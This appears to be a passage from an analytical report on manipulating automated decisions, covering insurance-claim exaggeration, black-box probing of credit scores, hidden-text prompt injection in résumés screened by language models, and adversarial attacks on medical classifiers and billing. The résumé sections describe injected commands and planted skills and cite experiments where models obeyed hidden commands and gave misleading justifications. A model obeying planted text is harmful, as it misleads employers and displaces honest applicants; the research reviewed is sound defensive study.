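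In a simplified version with invented numbers, each claimant has a real loss of between $1,000 and $9,000, with an average of $5,000, and only the claimant knows the amount. Exaggerating by *e* dollars costs the claimant *e*²/2000 dollars in false paperwork and trouble, so each extra dollar costs more to fake than the last. The insurer pays a fraction *a* of the amount claimed, plus or minus a fixed sum that keeps the average payment at $5,000. Exaggerating by *e* therefore raises the payment by *ae*, and the claimant chooses *e* = 1000*a* to maximize the net gain.

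| Paid per dollar claimed | Exaggeration | Claimant's cost of exaggerating | Payment for a $1,000 loss | Payment for a $9,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| $0.60 | $600 | $180 | $2,600 | $7,400 |
| $0.00 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

When the insurer pays a full dollar for each dollar claimed, everyone exaggerates by $1,000 and the insurer takes $1,000 off every claim. It pays the right amounts, but each claimant has wasted $500 on exaggerating, and anyone who reports honestly gets $1,000 too little. When the payment doesn't depend on the claim, nobody exaggerates, but someone with a $9,000 loss gets $4,000 too little.

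The best contract for people who dislike risk pays something between nothing and the full dollar for each dollar claimed. Paying slightly less than the full dollar reduces waste and exposes claimants to very little risk. Paying slightly more than nothing protects people with large losses and provokes very little exaggeration. An insurer that eliminated exaggeration would therefore be selling a worse product. If forgery tools halved the cost of any given exaggeration, claimants who are paid the full dollar would exaggerate by $2,000 and waste $1,000 each, so cheaper forgery would increase spending on it.

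In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, Crocker and Tennyson (2002) apply this reasoning to liability insurers and find that the best settlement strategy systematically underpays claims at the margin. The expected cost of litigation limits how much an insurer can underpay. Their evidence comes from car-injury settlements, and their model predicts the largest underpayment where exaggeration is easiest. In the model in *Hardball and the soft touch*, claimants can also make their losses more expensive to verify, and the optimal contract discourages this partly by overpaying losses that are easy to monitor.

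Tolerating collusion between a clinic and a patient can also make sense. Alger and Ma (2003) find that a health insurer should deter such collusion only if the provider is likely to be dishonest, because a contract that deters it has to treat even honest providers as dishonest.

These models may well overstate how much people cheat. Lammers and Schiller (2010) observe that both standard approaches assume selfish claimants, and they cite an estimate that about 10% of car insurance claims in Quebec involved some kind of fraud. In the example above everyone exaggerates, but many real claimants would not, even if it paid. The contract underpays these honest claimants because others exaggerate.

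### Are technical attacks likely?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that adversarial attacks are improbable in most business settings and that most companies shouldn't pay for models hardened against them. It compares an ordinary model that every attack defeats with a hardened one that no attack defeats, and treats all errors as equally bad. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, before counting the extra cost of training it.

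Average results from the image experiments by Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that, against an opponent with one target, full adversarial training would reduce total errors only if more than about 16% of inputs were attacks. For training against the known target, the threshold would be about 3%. If an error caused by an attack cost ten times as much as an ordinary one, as it might when the money has already gone abroad, the 3% threshold would fall to about 0.3%, which is still higher than a rate of twenty false claims in ten thousand (0.2%).

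Raff and colleagues also think that a capable attacker usually has an easier option. Someone who can get into a hospital's systems and subtly alter a scan could edit the patient's record instead. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for the average company, but evasion by outsiders with limited knowledge as realistic. These ratings rest largely on their own judgment. They make exceptions for governments, and for banks and other financial institutions where the rewards are high, so their reassurance doesn't cover public procurement and arguably doesn't cover insurance.

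Apruzzese and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at what attackers do. They argue that attackers rarely need gradients, the calculations that show which small change to an input would shift a model's output most. A search of a database of more than 1,600 AI failures found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Apruzzese and colleagues also conducted the study of 100 evasive phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The most common trick in those pages was changing the style of the company's name, and 16 pages left the name out. When they presented the work in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. For the phishing study, they searched only cases where the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed any attack that made it confidently wrong.

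None of this shows that manipulation itself is rare. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone, which would exclude a claimant who alters a receipt by hand, even though the insurer loses the same amount however the claimant chose the alteration. They did include a fraud in China in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. They sensibly conclude that the office should have used a better identity check, but the fraud still happened.

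Simple attacks can work, but not reliably. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested phishing detectors against realistic, low-effort evasion and found that it reduced performance by 3–10%, though some detectors were immune to the most realistic attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, where the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no access to the model. In 5,200 experiments, Khodayari and colleagues found that language models followed instructions planted in web content at most 8% of the time. Smaller models reading plain text followed them most often.

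Whether an attack with an 8% chance of success is worth trying depends on the penalty for being caught. With a $5,000 prize, a $20 cost and a $10,000 penalty, a detection rate of 3.7% is enough to deter the attempt. With no penalty, the detection rate must be 95%. The argument that attacks are improbable is therefore weakest when trying is cheap and there is no penalty for being caught, as for a job applicant with no hope of being hired otherwise.

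### Measuring what a rule rewards

An organisation can estimate some of these numbers before an attack by querying its own system. Shavit and Moses developed a method for finding which actions a decision rule rewards without seeing inside the rule. They list the actions a person can take, how each one changes the person's situation, and how much time or money is left. A program then searches for the sequence of actions that leads to the best final decision for that person.

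Researchers sent about 6 million combinations of answers to an online credit-score estimator from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which asked ten multiple-choice questions. They then simulated an average US household. If the household had several months and no debt, the best plan was to open several credit cards early, which lowered the score at first but raised it later. If it suddenly owed $10,000 and had only one month, the best move was to miss a payment. If it had the same debt but more time, the best move was to declare bankruptcy immediately and start rebuilding.

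A list of each input's immediate effect on the score would not have revealed these plans. Shavit and Moses prove that always taking the step with the largest immediate benefit is the best policy only for a narrow class of rules. Similarly, an insurer that tests one field at a time could miss two changes that have no effect separately but get a claim approved when made together.

Their study also included a cruder simulation in which a person could change any one answer without changing the others. Its advice was useless to an honest borrower, because it recommended either opening more cards without any new credit inquiries, which is impossible, or simply having less debt. But someone lying on a form can claim either one, unless the lender checks the answers against other records. To measure the incentive to lie, an auditor should let the program change any field that nobody verifies and assign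 a faking cost to each change. The change in the approval rate then estimates *p*, and the cost of the cheapest successful combination of changes is *c*.

Outsiders can run the same search if the system answers enough queries. Raff and colleagues suggest regular retraining, for example every quarter, because an attack built for the old model may fail on the new one. Retraining also makes the operator's own measurements out of date.

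## Hiring: hidden text and planted qualifications in résumés

A job applicant who expects rejection has little to lose by manipulating an application, and hiding text in a résumé takes almost no effort. The screening system reads words that the recruiter can't see. Applicants can buy or copy the method from social media, and since 2025 researchers have measured how often they use it and how it affects language models.

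### One file, two texts

A PDF résumé stores text along with instructions for drawing it, such as size, colour and position. A recruiter sees the displayed page, where white text on a white background is invisible. Screening software usually first extracts the text and discards these instructions, so it treats white and black text the same.

Software typically sorts the extracted text into fields such as skills, experience and education. It may compare these fields with the job requirements before a language model scores or ranks the candidates. A command addressed to the model (instruction injection) works only if it survives the sorting and reaches a model that obeys it. A planted skill (data injection) fits into the skills field and can help the applicant at every step, including in older systems that only count keywords. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring Real-World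 Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* that this is why applicants plant qualifications much more often than commands. They didn't test the explanation, but it is plausible. Training a model to ignore commands in a résumé wouldn't stop it from counting a planted skill, because the employer asked it to count skills.

Text extraction can also expose an applicant's hidden text. According to Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms*, applicant tracking systems strip out formatting, which makes white text visible to any recruiter who reads the extracted version. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) calls hidden text unreliable because some parsers take it in, some expose it and others break it. Applicants usually don't know which kind of parser an employer uses.

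### Two hundred thousand résumés

Zhang and colleagues made the first large count, using 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that also took part in the research. One dataset held 83,277 résumés from a system that matches applicants to jobs, covering July 2024 to November 2025. The other held 113,405 résumés from several employers' applicant-tracking systems, going back to July 2019. The company had removed names and contact details.

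Two detectors can be used to find hidden text in résumés. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first applies simple rules to flag text that is hard for a person to see because it is tiny, matches its background or leaves almost no ink on the page. These rules flag about 2% of résumés. A language model then reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to influence screening or an accident of formatting. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer uses a model that can read images to compare pictures of the pages with the extracted text and identify anything that appears only in the text.

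Both detectors used GPT-5 and both produced results for 62,029 résumés from the first dataset. Zhang and colleagues then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Number checked | Deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. If 60% of the 276 cascade-only alarms were real, that is about 166 cases. Adding the 517 from the first row gives 683 real cases out of 793 alarms, a precision of 86.1%. The same calculation gives 92.7% for the visual detector. The cascade detector's false alarms came mostly from decorative text, watermark fragments and odd headers, while the visual detector sometimes reported visible text as hidden. The visual detector also took about 25 seconds and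 cost 1.3 cents per résumé, while the cascade detector took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent, so Zhang and colleagues used the cascade detector for the full count.

It flagged 2,030 résumés: 993 in the first dataset (1.19%) and 1,037 in the second (0.91%). Manual checks, which covered only the first dataset, put its precision at 86.1%. If that precision held across both datasets, about 1,750 résumés were flagged correctly, or 0.9% of all those in the two datasets.

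General-purpose prompt-injection detectors did badly on the same kind of material. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged more than 90% of the clean résumés, which makes it useless to an employer. PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for commands, and most of the hidden text contained none. A hidden list of programming languages, for example, can have the same wording as a visible one. The comparison favors the new detectors, because both had already caught all 100 of the résumés with hidden text.

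### How many the detectors missed

Zhang and colleagues found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, and they take this as a sign that misses are rare. The sample is too small to show that. If 1% of the passed résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time. At 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence limit on that share is about 3%, well above the measured prevalence.

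If both detectors missed hidden content in 3% of the 61,151 résumés, about 1,800 cases went undetected, compared with roughly 720 real ones among the résumés that either detector flagged. The true prevalence in this group could then be about 4%, and the two detectors together would have found less than a third of the cases. Nothing suggests that the prevalence is that high, but the check can't rule it out. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand passed résumés hides something would have required examining about 3,000 of them and finding them all clean.

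The overlap between the detectors gives a more reassuring estimate of how many cases both missed, but it assumes that they miss cases for unrelated reasons. The visual detector caught 517 of the cascade detector's 683 real cases, or 76%. If it catches 76% of all cases and found 558, there are about 737 in total, and both detectors missed only about 13. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way from two rounds of trapping. The assumption may not hold here because both detectors rely on the same kind of text extraction and the same language model, so a trick that defeats one may well defeat the other.

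Zhang and colleagues didn't correct their prevalence estimate for missed cases, which make it too low, or for false alarms, which make it too high, so it may not be the conservative lower bound they call it. About 1% is a reasonable estimate for text that these methods can find, but it doesn't include false qualifications in ordinary black type.

### A peak in 2024

The study's abstract refers to a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but the rate had fallen in both datasets by late 2025. In the longer dataset, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and returned to its earlier range, at 0.67%, in the second half of 2025. In the shorter dataset, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

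Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection drove the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. Applicants may also have switched to methods the detector misses, or started having a chatbot rewrite their visible text for each job. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Kingery (2026) writes in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke University, that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This seems to refer to the estimated monthly count of résumés with hidden text, since the rate fell by a third over that period. If so, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold, and much of that growth may reflect hireEZ's own business. The larger count matters to whoever has to review the flagged résumés, but it doesn't mean that applicants had become more likely to cheat.

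### What applicants hide

Planted data made up 90.5% of the flagged cases in the first dataset and 95.7% in the second. The most common type was a hidden list of skills. Other cases contained hidden work experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already planting data in 2019, presumably to get past keyword filters, before employers commonly screened with language models.

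Only about 140 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained commands, or one in every 1,400 résumés examined. About 60% of these combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its task and praising the candidate, and 28% were simple requests. Zhang and colleagues found no optimisation-based attacks, which use a program to search for text that pushes a particular model towards the desired answer and is often meaningless to people. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers seldom need gradients. However, a detector that uses a language model to recognise manipulation might dismiss a meaningless string as a formatting error.

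The differences between groups of applicants were modest. In the first dataset, the rate was 1.26% among people with master's degrees and 1.07% among those with bachelor's degrees. It was lowest among people with doctorates, at 0.56%, but that figure is based on seven résumés. Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates in both datasets, and managers had the lowest. Applicants to technology companies accounted for the most cases because there were so many of them, but their rate was close to average.

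The study can't show how many of these people were trying to get a wrong decision. Kingery reports that the researchers did not set out to verify the résumés' claims, so some of the hidden skills may have been real. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, also told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. Those applicants would have benefited from someone else's manipulation or from an accident.

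### Surveys and counts

Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports that in a survey of 1,200 US job seekers, 41% admitted to using hidden text designed to get past AI filters. But Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star.

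The survey counts people who have ever used hidden text and the other figure counts résumés that contain it, but the two are still hard to reconcile. If 41% of applicants used hidden text and everyone sent the same number of applications, the users would have to include it in only about one application in 40 to produce a rate of 1%. Someone who believes it works would surely use it more often. It's more likely that many respondents took the question to include ordinary tailoring of keywords, or that the people who answered were unusual. The two sources also differ on who uses hidden text. *'Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters'* (Paoli, 2025) reports from the same survey that use was highest in IT, at 65%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found technology applicants close to average, at 1.26%.

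Greenhouse's figures from employers fit the counts better. Of the hiring managers it surveyed, 22% had caught an applicant hiding prompts in a résumé. If 1% of résumés contained hidden text, a manager who examined 25 résumés closely enough to notice it would have a 22% chance of finding at least one case. A large share of managers can therefore encounter the trick even though few applicants use it.

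ManpowerGroup, the largest US staffing firm, reports an unusually high rate. Its head of data analytics told the New York Times that it detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. A broader definition of hidden text probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés matched even the first, purely visual rules. ManpowerGroup's applicants may differ, or its detector may produce many more false positives. Outsiders can't tell without a manual check like the one at hireEZ.

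### Interviews after hidden text

Zhang and colleagues had résumés but no data on who got an interview or a job, and they chose not to test hidden text on live systems because that could have harmed real applicants. People also make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ, according to Kingery. The study therefore measures attempts but not how many succeeded.

The little evidence from real hiring comes from individual stories. One recent graduate told the New York Times that about 60 applications with her normal résumé had brought one interview. After she added hidden prompts, about 30 applications brought six, and a medical business hired her. If the two versions were equally effective, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about once in 200 times. But many people have tried the trick, and a reporter looking for successes will find the luckiest of them.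 She may also have applied for different jobs or at a better time of year.

Other applicants who hid text in their résumés had mixed results. A London consultant got five interview invitations within days of adding hidden praise for himself, but at least one recruiter found the text and rejected him. A British recruiter noticed a hidden command because he had turned all the text black, and the 23-year-old who wrote it did not get the job. In 2026, a Reddit user who had spent months applying without success reported getting an interview within 24 hours of adding a hidden command. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* describes this case and notes that nobody knows whether the command caused the interview.

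### Planted text in controlled tests

Experiments can show whether planted text changes a model's answer, but not whether it gets anyone hired. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired real LinkedIn profiles with job postings and asked models to classify each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then planted text in the profile, which could be a command, invented work experience, a list of keywords or a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They counted an attack as successful if the classification rose. The table gives average success rates for six of the twelve set-ups, with no defence in place.

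| Model | Command | Invented experience | Keywords | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.5% |

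Invented experience worked better than commands in ten of the twelve set-ups, which supports the idea that false claims can work when commands don't. The comparison is imperfect because the invented experience also included a statement that the candidate was a perfect match. Keywords were the weakest of the four types in ten set-ups. A list of skills, which is the text applicants most often hide, is therefore probably the least useful against a language model, though it may still work on a keyword filter.

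The small percentages may be partly due to chance, since a model can classify the same résumé differently on two runs, but chance can't explain rates above 90%. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, counts a score increase as a success only if it exceeds 10 points out of 100.

Mu and colleagues also had three people with hiring experience judge 61 candidate-job pairs. All three rejected the candidate in 19 pairs. The models accepted about 5% of these clearly unsuitable candidates before the attacks and 42% on average afterwards.

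### Ten candidates for one job

Baxi and colleagues tested the effect of self-promotional text by having two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, rank pools of ten invented candidates for an IT support job that required five years' experience. In some pools, all ten candidates had five years' experience, while in others, five had ten years and five had five. The added text was either descriptive, calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified, or instructive, telling the model to rank the candidate first.

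The table shows results over 100 rounds when only one candidate added the text. Each cell gives the average number of places gained, followed by the share of rounds in which the candidate moved up.

| Candidate who added the text | Model | Descriptive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, in an equal pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| Any, in an equal pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
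| Stronger, in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| Stronger, in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Weaker, in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| Weaker, in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

In an equal pool of ten, the average starting place is 5.5, so a candidate who always finished first would gain an average of 4.5 places, the most possible. DeepSeek's gain of 4.2 places is close to that limit. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often followed the instruction.

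Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally pass stronger ones. "Occasionally" seems fair for GPT-4o-mini or for descriptive text, but it understates the result for DeepSeek with instructive text. Five candidates out of ten can't average worse than eighth place, so the 6.5-place gain in that case means that the weaker candidate finished, on average, at 1.5 or better. In most rounds, someone with half the experience must have passed all five stronger candidates.

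As more candidates in an equal pool added the text, the share of them who moved up under DeepSeek fell steadily, and it approached zero once about eight of the ten had done so. Some decline in the average gain is unavoidable in a ranking. If *k* of the ten candidates add the text and take the top *k* places, their average gain is

$$\frac{11}{2}-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{10-k}{2},$$

which is 4.5 places for one manipulator, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and zero for ten. But the share who move up didn't have to fall so far. If the two honest candidates had dropped to the bottom, about two-thirds of the other eight would still have gained a place or two. It seems that the model also stopped treating the text as a reason to prefer anyone.

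Manipulation harms honest candidates because every place a manipulator gains is one that somebody else loses. In a pool of ten equal candidates, one successful manipulator pushes the other nine down by half a place each on average, which few of them would notice. Baxi and colleagues didn't report what happened to the candidates who added nothing to their résumés.

Hidden text helps an applicant less as more applicants use it, so its effect in real hiring depends on which prevalence figure is right. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, an applicant in a pool of 100 competes with about one other person who uses it, and the method is near its most effective. If 41% did, most of the advantage would already be gone. The experiment also leaves out much of real hiring, since it covers one job, measures quality only by years of experience, and ends before a recruiter reads anything.

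### Models that reason first

In tests by Mu and colleagues, planted text often succeeded less when models reasoned before answering. It succeeded about 95% of the time with GPT-5 Mini at minimal reasoning and about 21% at high reasoning. For the smaller Qwen3 8B, text at the end of the résumé succeeded 54% of the time without reasoning and 36% with it.

Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, looked instead at what a model writes after it has followed a hidden command. He compared a standard and a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B on three invented candidates for a data science job. The best candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics, while the worst had a business degree with mediocre grades and had worked as a supermarket cashier. Both versions recommended the best candidate when there was no manipulation, but switched to the cashier when his résumé contained a simple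 hidden command.

The two versions gave different reasons. The standard version's letter included an interest in Python that the cashier's résumé didn't mention, which a recruiter could discover by comparing the two. The reasoning version's letter contained no such invention. Its reasons were that a native German speaker would fit in best at an office in Mannheim and that the stronger candidate's research was narrow. These are judgements, so a recruiter can't check them against the résumé.

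A more complicated command, which asked the model to present specific weaknesses as strengths, had a different effect. The standard version did not praise the candidate's poor grade, which was the most absurd request. The reasoning version did, but it also wrote in the letter that it had "reframed" the candidate's basic database skills, which revealed the manipulation.

Wirth presents this as a case study and doesn't estimate how often any of it happens. The case study is compatible with the lower success rates that Mu and colleagues found, because reasoning may stop most attempts and still make the successful ones harder for a person to spot. If so, an employer shouldn't judge a screening model only by how often attempts to manipulate it succeed.

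The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and an employer in late 2026 may well use a much stronger one. The results don't show a trend that would predict how that model would behave. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, upgraded candidates whose résumés contained planted text about 91% of the time, compared with 39% for the older GPT-4o mini. An employer can learn more by testing its own system with its own settings than from these percentages.

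### Fraud or an answer to an opaque filter

Many recruiters regard hidden text as cheating. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools and finds it almost every week, told the New York Times that she rejects these candidates because she wants people who present themselves honestly. Recruiting News Network's *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes a résumé with about 1,500 hidden characters and a recruiter's worry about what it meant for jobs that depend on integrity. *AI Prompt Injections*, by the US law firm Mintz, reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding a command to the court's AI system in a petition, and that the court treated the hidden text itself as an attempt at manipulation. The parallel with résumés is rough, since lawyers have duties to a court that applicants don't owe an employer.

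Applicants reply that employers used AI first. The London consultant argued that if agencies may use AI to screen him, he may use it too. MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) introduces a column by the recruiter Deepali Vyas, who doesn't blame the candidates and thinks hiring systems reward people who can talk to machines over people who can do the job. In a survey of 1,066 US job seekers by Enhancv, a résumé-writing service, only 9.7% said that an employer had ever clearly told them AI was involved. Some recruiters know little about their own systems. Greenhouse found that 8% of US recruiters had no idea what their algorithms prioritised, and only 21% were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

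The tests by Mu and colleagues give this complaint some support. Three models classified the same 463 unmanipulated pairs of candidates and jobs, and all agreed on only 21% of them. One model accepted 80% of the candidates, while another accepted 20%. An applicant's chances may therefore depend heavily on which model the employer bought. Human reviewers were inconsistent too, with all three agreeing fully on only a third of their pairs.

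When a filter is unreliable, applicants have good reason to describe their real skills in the words of the job advertisement. Dartmouth calls this communication, not gaming. If it gets a qualified person past a filter that would have rejected them over vocabulary, the decision is right and was reached without manipulation. The software reads visible black text just as well as hidden white text, so applicants have little reason to hide real skills. Hiding text mainly helps when a recruiter who saw it would object, either because it is false or because it contains instructions to the model about what to decide.

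The harm also falls mostly on other applicants, who had no part in designing the filter. They lose places to manipulators, and the employer's response may harm them again. Mu and colleagues tried adding a one-sentence instruction to reject anyone trying to cheat. It made most attacks less successful, but in a test on candidates who had planted nothing, the model's acceptance rate fell from 46.2% to 33.7%.

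## Insurance claims and medical billing: altered evidence and chosen codes

Unlike a job applicant who has to hide text in a résumé from the recruiter, a doctor who wants an insurer to pay may have nothing to hide, because the doctor writes the record that the insurer relies on. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gave the first full account of what this could mean for AI. US doctors and hospitals already shaped their records to influence what insurers paid, and insurers already used software to look for unjustified claims. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before they paid. Anyone who could secretly change the algorithm's answer could then redirect a great deal of money.

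The 2018 paper is mostly about images. When Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues returned to the subject in *Science* in 2019, they also wrote about billing codes. According to the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), they widened the scope because most machine learning in the healthcare industry was processing claims inside insurance companies, and because the best existing examples of attack-like behaviour came from providers who manipulated those claims.

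### Three image classifiers

For their 2018 experiments, Finlayson and colleagues adapted ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of moles. They attacked each model in two ways. In the first attack, a program chooses pixel changes that increase the model's error but are too small for a person to see. The second attack adds a visible, computed patch to the image, and the same patch works on any image.

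The attacker had either the model itself or only a separately trained model of the same design. The table gives the share of images that the models classified correctly. In the last row, the patch came from a real medical image rather than a calculation.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Pixel changes, attacker has the model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
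| Pixel changes, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, attacker has the model | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computed patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Even the attacker without access to the model knew its design, which most claimants wouldn't. Finlayson and colleagues thought this was realistic because medical developers mostly adapt the same few networks and are likely to publish which one they used. The attacks also aimed for errors in both directions, from healthy to diseased and the reverse. A dishonest dermatologist only wants harmless moles to look malignant, and the 37.9% figure doesn't show how often that change succeeded.

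The frauds in the paper were hypothetical. In one, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model confirms that surgery is necessary, and a dermatologist alters the images in borderline cases. Experts often disagree about such cases, so a human reviewer would struggle to show that anything was wrong. In another, an eye doctor sticks a patch on the camera lens. One defence that Finlayson and colleagues proposed was to store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, but this would fail against the patch because the image is already misleading when the camera records it.

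In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues predicted that fraudsters might first submit photographs of other patients' moles, then start making invisible changes to images once insurers began checking whose mole was shown. They acknowledged that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack of this kind in health care.

No publicly documented case seems to have appeared since. Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023), in *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, describe an experiment in which a small change to an X-ray made a model classify a benign tumour as malignant, which would have entitled the patient to a much larger payment. Their example of slightly altered photographs of car damage is hypothetical. They also thought that insurers' text-based services were fairly safe for the time being, because an attacker can't change words as gradually as pixels. The experiments with planted text in résumés show that this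 judgement no longer holds.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* studies attacks on models that give medical advice. In its experiments, manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and could give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions. The paper names drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might benefit from such attacks, but it doesn't report that any of them has carried one out.

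Generative tools may be one reason why invisible changes to images have been confined to research. If a dermatologist subtly alters the pixels in a photo of a harmless mole, a human reviewer still sees a harmless mole. A generated picture of a malignant mole could fool both the software and the reviewer, and the dermatologist could make it without knowing how the insurer's model works.

### The codes on a bill

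Upcoding means billing for a more expensive service related to the one performed, and it requires no image. After a visit, the provider translates the doctor's notes into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the insurer's software decides mainly from those codes. An upcoded bill contains a valid code and looks normal to a person reading it. The discrepancy appears only when someone compares the bill with the medical record or asks the patient.

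This certainly happens. Finlayson and colleagues called it rampant and gave exaggerated anaesthesia times as another example of shaping a bill. Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) reports that Finlayson described such billing games as "proto-adversarial attacks". The term fits less well when a hospital bills for a service it didn't perform, because the insurer's model has received a false fact and even a perfect model would pay.

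Choosing a combination of true codes is closer to an attack on the model. In one example from the *Science* article, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Each code is true, and the advice arguably helps patients get care. If the policy covers treatment for high blood pressure, the doctor has avoided a mistaken refusal, but if it excludes treatment for metabolic syndrome, leaving out that code has led to a payment that the rules forbid.

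Estimates of the cost of healthcare fraud are very rough guesses, because most of it is never detected. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites a range of 3% to 10% of US health spending, or just over $100 billion to almost $400 billion in 2019. These figures cover every kind of fraud, including kickbacks and bills for visits that never happened.

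### Software that suggests codes

Hospitals increasingly let AI choose billing codes. Nasser (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, describes language software that extracts the relevant facts from a doctor's free-text notes and proposes codes. Developers tested one such system on 300,000 emergency visits. Other tools generate the notes from audio of the consultation.

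A hospital can earn more from such software without cheating, because people forget to bill for things. Nasser describes an electronic charging system that raised an anaesthesia department's annual revenue by 3%. The studies Nasser cites also found that human coders had error rates of 38% in anaesthesia, 41% in orthopaedic surgery, 46% in general surgery and 80% in ear, nose and throat surgery. With error rates this high, one wrong code is almost no evidence of intent.

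The financial incentive is clearer. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports a Peterson Health Technology Institute finding that one health system gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month. For a system with 500 providers, that would be about $6 million a year. Some of the gain may be payment for work the system used to forget to bill, but that may not explain all of it.

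Coding software can produce wrong payments without anyone deciding to upcode. A vendor can adjust its software to find more billable diagnoses, a finance manager can buy whichever product brings in the most revenue, and a busy doctor can accept the suggestions. All three may believe they are correcting omissions. The hospital then benefits from any wrong payment, but an investigator would have trouble finding anyone who wanted it. The practice becomes targeted manipulation if somebody knows the suggested codes are false and keeps using them.

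### A tripling of recorded anaemia

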